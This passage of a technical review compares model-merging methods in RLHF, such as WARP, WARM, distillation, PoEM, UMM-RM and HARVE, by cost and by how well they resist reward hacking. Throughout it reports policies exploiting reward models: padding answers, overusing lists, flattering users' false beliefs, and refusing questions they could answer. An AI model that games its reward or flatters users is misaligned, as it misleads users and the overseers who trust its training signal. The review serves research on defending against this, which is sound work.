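Ramé and colleagues did not publish GPU-hours for *WARP*, but step counts are a good guide to relative compute because every run had the same task. They trained two policies per iteration, with 128 answers in each batch. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. The table gives the running total of steps across all runs.

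| | Total steps | Relative to one run | Answers generated | Steps one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 9,000 | 1.0 | 1.15 million | 9,000 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 18,000 | 2.0 | 2.30 million | 9,000 |
| Iteration 2 | 32,000 | 3.6 | 4.10 million | 16,000 |
| Iteration 3 | 46,000 | 5.1 | 5.89 million | 23,000 |
| Iteration 4 | 56,000 | 6.2 | 7.17 million | 28,000 |
| Iteration 5 | 66,000 | 7.3 | 8.45 million | 33,000 |

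The best model came from the third iteration and took 5.1 times as much training as a single run. In the comparison with Mistral 7B v0.2, the first iteration produced about 70% of the gain with 9,000 extra steps, and the next two produced the rest with another 28,000.

The last column shows how long a developer has to wait. The two training runs in an iteration can run at the same time on separate GPUs, so three iterations take only as long as 23,000 steps, although they use the compute of 46,000. Iterations have to follow one another because each starts from the previous result. Merging five 9,000-step runs in a single iteration would use almost as much compute, 45,000 steps, but would finish in the time of one run.

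### Why merging looks both cheap and expensive

Whether merging saves compute depends on how many balances of the rewards the developer wants to offer. Offering every balance of three rewards in steps of 0.1 would take 66 separate training runs, or three runs and a merge. If the developer wants only one fixed balance, a single run on the combined reward is enough, and merging multiplies the training compute by the number of source models.

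The cost of merging also depends on who paid to train the source models. Someone who averages public models pays only for minutes of computation and some testing. Merging adds similarly little to the costs of a company that would have trained the specialist models anyway.

Neither justification applies to WARP, which trains all its runs on one reward in order to merge them. Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug". They argue that alignment training had used little compute compared with pre-training, and that WARP gives developers a way to turn more compute into a better model. This argument is reasonable if the compute would otherwise go unused, but it is weaker now that a single RL run can take 100,000 GPU-hours, because developers evidently have other ways to use more compute for RL.

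The reply would be convincing if WARP beat a single policy trained with the whole budget. That policy could train for 46,000 steps with the same moving anchor, or for fewer steps with larger batches, and the team could then interpolate it back towards its starting weights. The main experiments in *WARP* include no such run. Its outcome is hard to guess, because a longer run would probably drift further and exploit the reward model more, but interpolating back might undo some of that.

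The closest test is in *To Mix or To Merge*, which used verifiable rewards and merged specialists in different tasks. One model trained on all five tasks for 1,000 steps averaged 61.18 over nine benchmarks, while five specialists trained for 200 steps each and then merged averaged 57.03. The total steps were equal, but if GPU-hours are proportional to steps, the mixed run used about 27% more compute (10,050 GPU-hours against about 7,900). When the specialists trained for 400 steps each and were merged with TIES, the merged model averaged 61.00, but the training took nearly 15,800 GPU-hours. On this evidence, mixed training is the more efficient way to get one model for several tasks.

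The mixed run had an unexpected drawback. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer. Averaged over four tests, the starting model scored 83.3, the weight-merged model 82.3 and the mixed model 58.1. The researchers tried only one wording of the question, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

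Wu, Yang and colleagues also compared merging with a mixed run and with distillation, in which a single new model learns from the specialists. They merged by summing the task vectors and multiplying the sum by 0.6. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the costs include training the specialists for the methods that need them.

| | Qwen3-4B, score | GPU-hours | Qwen3-8B, score | GPU-hours |
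|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, each on its own task | 63.9 | 5,220 | 53.8 | 4,670 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 5,220 | 53.7 | 4,670 |
| One mixed run | 62.3 | 3,042 | 54.6 | 3,138 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 5,960 | 53.2 | 5,569 |

Merging had a higher average score than the mixed run on the smaller model and a lower one on the larger model, and it cost at least 49% more on both. Instruction following dropped sharply, which can't be seen in the averages. On IFBench, which tests this skill, the 4B specialist scored 49.0, the merged model 41.0 and the mixed model 39.8. Training in mathematics, science or coding helped with the other two, but nothing the other specialists learned helped with following instructions. The same loss may occur in RLHF, where goals such as politeness or safety may have little in common with the rest.

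None of this settles WARP's case, because its runs share a reward and there is nothing to mix.

### Cost and flexibility of the alternatives

The four main alternatives to merging differ in how much they cost to train, how much they cost to use, and how easy it is to change the balance between goals later. In the table, k is the number of goals.

| Method | Training | Models run per answer | To change the balance |
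|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | k runs | 1 | Average again, then test |
| One run on mixed rewards | 1 run | 1 | Train again |
| Policy conditioned on preference weights | 1 run covering many balances | 1 | Change the numbers in the prompt |
| Combining models while decoding | k runs | k or k + 1 | Change the weights immediately |
| Distillation from several teachers | k runs and a distillation run | 1 | Distil again |

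A conditioned policy needs only one training run and one model, and each user can set the balance between goals. The training is harder, though, because the policy has to learn to behave differently for every balance. Xie, Ban and colleagues found that MO-ODPO responded weakly to the numbers that set the balance, which suggests that this training can fail. Adding a goal also means retraining the whole policy, as Jang and colleagues found when they added two styles.

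### Combining models while they write

Another way to combine policies is to leave their weights alone and combine their probabilities for each token. This follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). If the desired reward is α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, and π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for the two rewards, then the best policy for the combination is proportional to

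π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^α₁ · (π₂/π₀)^α₂

When the α's add up to one, π₀ cancels out. Suppose two policies each have an α of ½ and only two words are possible. One policy gives the first word a probability of 80%, and the other gives it 40%. The combined probability is proportional to √(0.8 × 0.4) for the first word and √(0.2 × 0.6) for the second, so the first word ends up with 62%.

This rule has a firmer basis than weight averaging, which depends on linear mode connectivity. But it is exact only for complete answers and perfectly trained policies, so applying it one token at a time is an approximation. It also takes more compute, because combining three policies requires running three models for every token, or four if π₀ does not cancel, for as long as people use the system.

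*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) names two earlier methods that use the rule. MOD combines policies that were each trained on a single goal. DeRa applies the rule to one aligned model and its starting model to change the strength of the KL penalty after training. This is roughly like interpolating towards the starting model, but it combines the models' probabilities instead of their weights.

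In both methods the user picks the shares or tests many of them. PoEM instead calculates the shares for a new reward, to predict the result of RL on that reward without a training run. It scores a small set of sample answers with the new reward and subtracts the average for each prompt. It then finds the shares α for which β · Σ αₖ log(πₖ/π₀), centred in the same way, best matches those scores. It uses a second set of answers to measure how much of the variation in the reward this fit explains. Hamidieh and colleagues call this proportion coverage and recommend a new training run when it is low.

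They tested the method mostly on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained a policy with RL on each new reward for comparison. For combinations of learned reward models, PoEM obtained between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from RL. In all eleven cases, it was also closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Rewards that were not combinations of the old ones were harder to predict for. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage.

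One experiment shows how this could save money. It used five policies trained on small reward models to predict the result of RL on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the real run's reward gain, and the predicted policy was closer to the real run's policy than the policy from a second real run was. To make the prediction, the large reward model only had to score the sample answers.

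PoEM also helps explain why nearly orthogonal task vectors can still merge well. Twenty policies trained on different rewards had almost orthogonal weight changes, but their probability changes varied in only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Averaging the probability changes also weakened them, much as averaging orthogonal task vectors does, and for some sets of policies the team had to scale the result back up.

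Someone using PoEM to preview reward hacking could miss a rare flaw in a new reward if none of the sample answers show it, even though RL could find it. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether their method predicts unintended effects.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

Several laboratories now combine their RL-trained specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The new model, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt, the teacher, then reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token. Training moves the student towards the teacher by reducing the KL divergence between them. In the simplest version, each token earns the student

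log( π_teacher / π_student )

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 90%, the token's score is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 10%, the score is −1.61. This feedback is much more detailed than in ordinary RLHF, which gives one score for a whole answer. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' experiments, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first third of training.

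In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi describes using this method instead of merging weights, with teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into one student for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and says this avoids the losses common with weight merging and mixed RL. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. Most of these teachers specialise in technical skills. The case closest to ordinary RLHF is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where one of two teachers specialises in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

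Xiaomi says its student keeps the best teacher's performance in every area, but in the company's own results the student matched or beat the best teacher on only eight of twelve benchmarks.

| | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
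| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The best available teacher for creative writing was the student itself before distillation, so the drop in creative writing means the student lost some of an ability it already had. Creative writing is also the area on this list where human taste matters most.

Distillation takes little computation once the teachers exist. Wu, Yang and colleagues used 741 GPU-hours for the 4B model and 899 for the 8B model, or 14% and 19% of the GPU-hours spent training the specialists. Each answer needs only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't add to the computation for a given batch. Storing them is harder. The twelve Solar teachers have 250 billion parameters each and don't fit on the GPUs together, so the system keeps them in ordinary memory and swaps one at a time onto the GPUs. DeepSeek compares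 the full probability distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because using only the chosen token made training noisy. The Motif team used only the chosen token, which is simpler, and generated one answer per prompt.

Distillation's extra compute doesn't clearly produce a better average score than merging. Distillation scored slightly below merging on both of Wu, Yang and colleagues' models. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it averaged 61.57 against 61.00 for TIES merging, but took another 1,452 GPU-hours. Distillation was much better at preserving skills that the other specialists did not share. On IFBench, the distilled 4B model scored 47.3 and the merged one 41.0.

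Distillation also shares some of merging's weaknesses. *MOPD* (2026) reports that training went smoothly when the teachers had the same origin as the student. Replacing the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. One teacher can also outweigh the others. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Rescaling each subject's feedback helped, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher.

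Developers can combine the two methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialist models for image-and-text tasks, then uses the merged model as the student and the same specialists as its teachers.

### GTR-Turbo: a teacher made from old checkpoints

*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a teacher without training any specialists. It saves a checkpoint after each RL update, merges all the past checkpoints with TIES, and uses the merged model to guide the policy's reasoning for the rest of the run. In one version, the policy is trained to imitate reasoning generated by the teacher. In the other, the teacher only computes probabilities for the policy's own reasoning, and the policy loses reward for diverging from them. This penalty resembles the one WARP applies with its moving anchor.

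The agents were based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, and were trained to play a card game called Points24. The earlier method, GTR, used GPT-4o as a paid teacher to correct the agent's reasoning. The costs below cover only the teacher.

| | Success rate | Time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no teacher | 4% | 86 hours | $0 |
| GTR, with GPT-4o | 41% | 191 hours | $308 |
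| GTR-Turbo, imitation | 48% | 168 hours | $217 |
| GTR-Turbo, KL penalty | 54% | 89 hours | $115 |

The merged teacher requires no training and no paid outside model, but it occupies a second GPU, which accounts for the $115. The version with the KL penalty is faster because processing an existing answer takes much less time than generating one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, this version took 78 hours and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 164 hours and 16% for GTR.

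Merging helped here even though Ramé and colleagues gained nothing from averaging the checkpoints of one run. The two results may be compatible, because PPO without a teacher collapsed into repetitive, incoherent text on Points24, so a steadier model could help more there than in WARP's stable runs. Wei and colleagues also found that a KL penalty towards the fixed starting model didn't produce the same steady improvement. They expect the method to fail when the starting model succeeds less than about 5% of the time, because its checkpoints then contain too little worth teaching.

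## Merging reward models to make them harder to exploit

The methods described so far merge policies and leave the reward model's errors in place. Developers can also merge reward models before training any policy on them. Research on merged reward models provides the clearest measurements of how merging affects reward hacking, because researchers tracked a control reward while training policies against merged and unmerged reward models.

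### How WARM builds a reward model

For *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned ten reward models on the same preference data and averaged the weights of the best ones. All ten started from the same pre-trained language model, which kept their weights close enough to average. Before fine-tuning, the team trained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score, and used that layer to start every run.

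The runs also had to differ for averaging to help. The team gave each run a different data order and varied the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of a network's units randomly switched off during training. They took the starting weights from three points in one supervised fine-tuning run, at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Averaging two checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well than averaging separate runs, and *WARP* later found the same for policies.

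The team ranked the ten reward models by their accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries unlike those in the training data. They then averaged the best two, the best six or all ten in equal shares, and used the result as the proxy reward.

### Delaying the collapse of the control reward

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google model prompted to imitate human preferences, labelled the training data. The reward models were PaLM-XXS models, which are much smaller. The control reward came from a separately pre-trained reward model of intermediate size, which agreed with the labels on 80.1% of the 92,000 comparisons.

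In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen with the averaged reward models had a higher control reward than those chosen with either of the two best single models, and averaging six models worked better than averaging two. PaLM-L preferred the summaries chosen with the averaged models to randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. Best-of-n showed little sign of reward hacking, since the summaries kept improving as n rose to 1,000.

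Reinforcement learning did produce hacking, with the control reward rising, peaking and then collapsing, much as in the overoptimisation curve. Averaging two reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse compared with using one, and averaging six improved on averaging two. Averaging all ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. The best KL penalty was also lower with an averaged reward model, so the policy could move further from the starting model before its summaries got worse.

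The best policy trained on six averaged reward models, taken after 3,500 steps, won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The judge was again PaLM-L, whose choices Ramé and colleagues call the "oracle" preference. The term is fair in the sense that the reward models were trained to predict those choices. But if PaLM-L is biased toward long summaries, both the training labels and the final judgments will reflect that bias. The experiment therefore shows that averaging reduces the errors reward models make in learning a judge's preferences, but it had no human judges who could reveal errors in the preferences themselves.

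Averaging achieved this with almost no gain in ordinary accuracy. In the tests on pairs of reward models, single and averaged models all had accuracies between about 75.8% and 76.5% on the new summaries. A developer who compared reward models only by accuracy could easily have missed the benefit.

### What averaging does to memorised errors

To test the effect of bad labels, Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels and retrained the reward models. They then compared averaging two models' weights with averaging their scores, as an ensemble does.

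| Comparisons | Averaged weights against averaged scores |
|---|---|
| Training data with reversed labels | Much lower agreement with the wrong labels |
| Training data with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New comparisons of the same kind | About equal or slightly more accurate |
| Summaries from different policies | More accurate |

The reward models in one pair agreed with just under half of the reversed labels. Without memorisation, they would have agreed with only about a quarter, judging by their accuracy on new comparisons. Averaging the models' weights removed some of this memorisation, but averaging their scores did not.

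Ramé and colleagues explain the difference between averaging reward models' scores and averaging their weights with a simplified two-layer reward model. The first layer detects features of an answer, such as bullet points, and the second sets how much each feature adds to the score. Each training run learns a feature fully, in both layers, or not at all. If a share p of the runs learn a feature, averaging their scores gives it p times its full effect. Averaging their weights scales the feature by p in each layer, so it has p² times its full effect.

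| Runs that learned the feature, out of five | Effect left by averaging scores | Effect left by averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 36% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% |

With L layers, the effect would be p to the power of L, which would further weaken features that few runs learned. The real difference is probably much smaller, since fine-tuning usually makes small changes, for which the two kinds of averaging give nearly the same result. In *WARM*, their accuracy differed by at most a few points.

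The filter depends on how many runs learned a feature, regardless of whether the feature is a good guide to quality. It weakens a useful insight that only one run found as much as a memorised mistake. Suppose all the runs learned to reward length, but only half learned to check a summary for a subtle factual error. Averaging the weights leaves the length bias at full strength and cuts the factual check to a quarter. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies mainly on length, the average probably will too.

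Reversing labels at random also makes the test easier for averaging than real preference data would. Random mistakes have no common pattern, so different runs are likely to memorise them differently, whereas every run can learn a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) independently supports the main result in a test of WARM with PPO on Gemma2-2B. Under ordinary PPO, the win rate fell while the proxy reward kept rising, and WARM substantially reduced this decline. The study's own method, PAR, ended with a higher win rate than WARM. PAR passes the reward through an S-shaped curve, so raising an already high score adds very little to the policy's reward. It needs only one reward model, so it takes less compute to try first.

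### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined the limits of combining reward models. They averaged scores rather than weights, but their design separates variety that comes from pre-training from variety that comes from fine-tuning, and both kinds matter for either method. They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes.

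They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. The members of a "pretrain ensemble" had different pre-training, while those of a "finetune ensemble" differed only in fine-tuning. For best-of-64 sampling on the Reddit summaries, the table shows how often a larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
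|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Both ensembles helped, but varying the pre-training helped at least about twice as much, because reward models with the same pre-training make similar choices. At the largest size, two models with the same pre-training picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models with different pre-training. Yet all 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

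The difference was larger under reinforcement learning. In the following results for a helpful assistant, the policies were trained with the smallest reward models, and the larger reward model scored their answers.

| Proxy reward | KL penalty of 0.05 | KL penalty of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Halving the penalty let the policies optimise harder, and all three scores fell. The finetune ensemble started with a higher score than the single model but lost slightly more. The pretrain ensemble lost much less. Weight averaging needs reward models that share a pre-trained model, so it can combine only the kind found in a finetune ensemble. The result is consistent with *WARM*, where averaging did delay the collapse, but it suggests that averaging can't use the most useful kind of variety.

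Even the pretrain ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained the helpful assistant, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in that data, so annotators had shown no preference for lists that the reward models could have learned. Policies trained on three of the five individual reward models showed the same shift towards lists. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Neither cleaning the labels nor averaging the models would fix this kind of error.

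Some arithmetic shows how quickly shared errors limit the gain from averaging scores. Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of M models is then

σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance by 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 40%, and adding more models can never bring it above 50%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that if the reward models are unbiased, the trained policy's expected gold reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n as the number of models n grows. This guarantee doesn't apply when the models share errors, as models fine-tuned from one base tend to.

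An ensemble can also lower the reward when its members disagree, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores. This helps with errors that only one model makes. But if five reward models all overrate a padded answer by one point, the error doesn't increase their disagreement, so the penalty can't correct it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the choice between a mean, a median and more cautious rules made little difference.

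Later experiments found shared errors in much more varied groups of judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and a policy trained on their average score. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the score kept rising. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the score easier to exploit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when language-model judges shared a doubt about some kind of answer, the policy learned to refuse questions that called for it, even when it knew the correct answer. Combining the judges into a jury did not prevent this. Weight averaging has the same limit. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that neither averaged reward models nor the other defences tested could resolve a bias running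 through the preference data without making the answers worse.

### The cost of scoring an answer

An ensemble of M reward models has to score every answer M times, while an averaged model scores it once. For one of WARP's 9,000-step runs, an ensemble of six would need 6.9 million scorings instead of 1.15 million, and six times the memory. Ramé and colleagues therefore tested ensembles of only two models. Their averaged pair did better than the ensemble of the same two models, but *WARM* does not show how an ensemble of six would have compared with the average of six.

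Averaging is more efficient than an ensemble only once the reward models are trained. Both methods require M training runs first, although training a reward model usually takes much less compute than training a policy with it. Unlike models that are averaged, the members of an ensemble can have different architectures and pre-training, and their disagreement can be used as a sign that a reward is unreliable. Google trained Gemma 3 with both averaged reward models and automatic checks of code and mathematics, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

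### UMM-RM: training experts, then merging them

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gets the variety from a single training run. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a router selects which to use for each token. Fu and Xue make eight copies of these layers from the supervised starting model. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. For each token, the router selects two, four or six of the other seven, which supply the remaining 25%.

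After training this network on preferences, Fu and Xue average the eight experts back into one ordinary layer. The shared expert keeps its 75% share, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs divides the remaining 25% among the others. The experts began as identical copies, so they should still be close enough to merge. The finished reward model has the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

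| TinyLlama-1.1B reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Mixture of experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| UMM-RM | 2 hours | 382 ms |

The researchers then trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4.1 nano compare their answers. These are the results for the version with six active experts.

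| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on an ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained on the mean of four reward models | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Starting model | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

A larger reward model, based on LLaMA2-13B, provided the control reward. The control reward collapsed when the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. When the policy trained on UMM-RM, the control reward peaked higher and then declined, but stayed well above its final level with the ordinary model. The UMM-RM versions with four and six active experts also generally scored above a WARM-style average of three reward models.

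It is less clear that merging caused the improvement. With six active experts, the control reward of the unmerged network kept rising for most of training, while that of the merged one peaked and fell. With four, the merged network did better. The seven smaller experts each make up less than 4% of the merged model on average, so it consists mostly of the shared expert. The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline. On one test of helpfulness, it picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The lead over the starting model, 36.4% to 29.3%, gives a more cautious estimate of the benefit. The control model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

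### HARVE: removing a known error directly

Merging reward models doesn't remove an error they all share. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes such errors by editing the last layer of a finished reward model, with no further training. That layer, the reward head, is a list of numbers, w. The model represents an answer as another list, h, and the score is the dot product w · h.

The method needs pairs of answers in which one is good and the other contains a known trick, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. HARVE keeps the pairs in which the reward model scored the trick higher. For each kind of trick, it averages the difference between the two representations to get a direction that points from good answers to deceptive ones. If P is the projection onto all these directions, the edited reward head is

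w_new = w − α · P · w

If a step along one such direction originally added 2 points to the score, it adds nothing with α = 1 and subtracts half a point with α = 1.25. The team chose α separately for each reward model, and all eight values lay between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalises the features it once rewarded.

To test this, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of trick, many of them in legal writing. The good and bad answers in the legal pairs had nearly equal average lengths, so a preference for long answers could not explain the results. For each reward model, the team edited out the three or four legal tricks that had fooled it most. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the good answer scored higher.

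| Reward model | Edited tricks, before | After | Other tricks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 46.5 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.9 | 84.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternLM2-reward, 20B | 73.2 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the edited tricks, though their figures for the eight models average 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same examples produced smaller gains for every model. They also write that performance on the other tricks improved for all eight models, but it fell slightly for the first, third and fourth models in the table.

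HARVE and averaging could work together, since an averaged reward model has a single reward head like any other. Averaging would weaken errors that only some runs learned, and HARVE would remove known errors that all of them share. But no one has yet trained a policy against a reward model edited with HARVE, and training can lead a policy to exploit errors that no benchmark lists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Researchers collected the tricks a policy had learned, retrained the reward model to resist them, and trained a policy on the new version. That policy's reward kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell, and most of the tricks it used were new.

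## Which reward-hacking habits survive averaging

Averaging reward models weakens errors few of them learned and keeps errors they all learned. Merging policies should affect reward hacking in much the same way. Most of the argument for this comes from the formulas for merging, and experiments have tested only a small part of it.

### Shared and run-specific changes

Suppose two runs start from the same model. Split each task vector into a part that both runs have in common, s, and a part that belongs to one run alone:

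τ₁ = s + e₁

τ₂ = s + e₂

Assume that e₁ and e₂ are equally long and lie at right angles to s and to each other. An equal linear average adds this to the starting model:

s + ½·e₁ + ½·e₂

Spherical interpolation multiplies each task vector by about 0.71 when the two are nearly at right angles, so it adds

1.41·s + 0.71·e₁ + 0.71·e₂

Linear averaging fully preserves a hack that comes from the part the runs share, and spherical interpolation strengthens it. Both methods weaken a hack that comes from the part specific to one run.

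This needs a correction before it fits *WARP*. Under these assumptions, the cosine of the angle between the task vectors equals the fraction of their squared length that is shared. With McClendon's cosine of 0.10, the shared part s would be about 32% as long as a whole task vector, and at exactly 90° there would be no shared part. Yet the runs in *WARP* were about 90° apart and had all learned to raise the same reward.

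Different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. Let h measure a habit, such as the average length of an answer. For small changes to the weights, a task vector τ changes h by about g · τ, where g lists how strongly h responds to each weight. A merge with coefficients c₁ and c₂ changes h by

c₁ · (g · τ₁) + c₂ · (g · τ₂)

The strength of a habit in the merged model depends only on how much each run changed that habit, regardless of which weights the run used. If both runs made answers 100 words longer, linear averaging also makes them 100 words longer, while spherical interpolation makes them 141 words longer. If only one run did, the increases are 50 and 71 words.

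The table gives the strength of a habit after merging, as a share of its strength in a run that learned it.

| Merge of two runs at right angles | Both runs learned it | One run learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | 100% | 50% |
| Spherical interpolation | 141% | 71% |
| Spherical interpolation, then towards the start with η = 0.3 | 42% | 21% |

In every row, a habit shared by the runs ends up twice as strong as a habit from only one run. Merging changes the mix of habits, whether they are hacks or useful skills, and the choice of method affects only their overall strength. Merging five runs shifts the mix further. Linear averaging keeps a shared habit at 100% and cuts a one-run habit to 20%. WARP's step-by-step spherical procedure would raise the shared habit to 219% and leave a one-run habit at between 31% and 54%, depending on when that run joined the merge.

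RAM and RAM+ keep or enlarge parameter changes found in only one model, and TIES does much the same with large changes. All three should therefore preserve a reward hack learned in a single run just as well as a skill learned in a single run.

*SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety training, provides weak evidence that the merging method affects safety. Linear averaging gave similar results with and without DARE. TIES improved safety for Llama-2 trained on school mathematics, but did worse in the other tests and sometimes made the model more harmful. The cause is unknown, so these results can't confirm the explanation above.

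Merging also keeps any hack already in the starting model, because every task vector measures change from that model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for hacking under verifiable rewards, when researchers filtered cheating examples out of the supervised data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout the RL that followed. Filtering requires a reliable way to recognise cheating, but a developer has to do it only once for every later run to benefit.

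### When half the change leaves most of the habit

The percentages above are based on the assumption that behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. That assumption can be badly wrong for the many habits that are closer to a choice between two actions.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability σ(z), where z is the log-odds of agreeing. In the starting model, z is −4, which gives a probability of about 2%. One training run teaches the model to flatter and raises z, while a second run doesn't change z. Even if merging scales the change in z exactly according to the formulas, the change in probability doesn't scale by the same factor.

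| Flattery in the run that learned it | After linear averaging | After spherical interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (z = 1) | 18% | 39% |
| 98% (z = 4) | 50% | 84% |
| 99.995% (z = 10) | 95% | 99.7% |

The second and third runs would be hard to tell apart in an ordinary test, but after linear averaging the second flatters half the time and the third almost always. RLHF can easily make a habit as strong as the third run's. Under the exact solution of its objective, a flattering answer that scores 1.4 points higher than an honest one raises z by 14 at β = 0.1, enough to take it from −4 to 10. Averaging can nearly remove a weaker habit. For example, averaging the 73% run with four clean ones would reduce its flattery to 5%.

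Real merges can be even further from proportional. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B on different safety tasks. One learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The cosine between their task vectors was 0.011, so the vectors were almost exactly at right angles.

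| | Harm levels judged correctly | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Model trained to judge harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Model trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Mean of the two trained models | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Linear averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% |

Linear averaging produced refusal almost twice as strong as the mean of the two models, and judgement fell below the 25% expected from random guessing, so behaviour did not change in proportion to the weights. The team also tried spherical interpolation and got nearly the same result, but they applied it to the full weights, which are almost parallel, so this does not test WARP's version.

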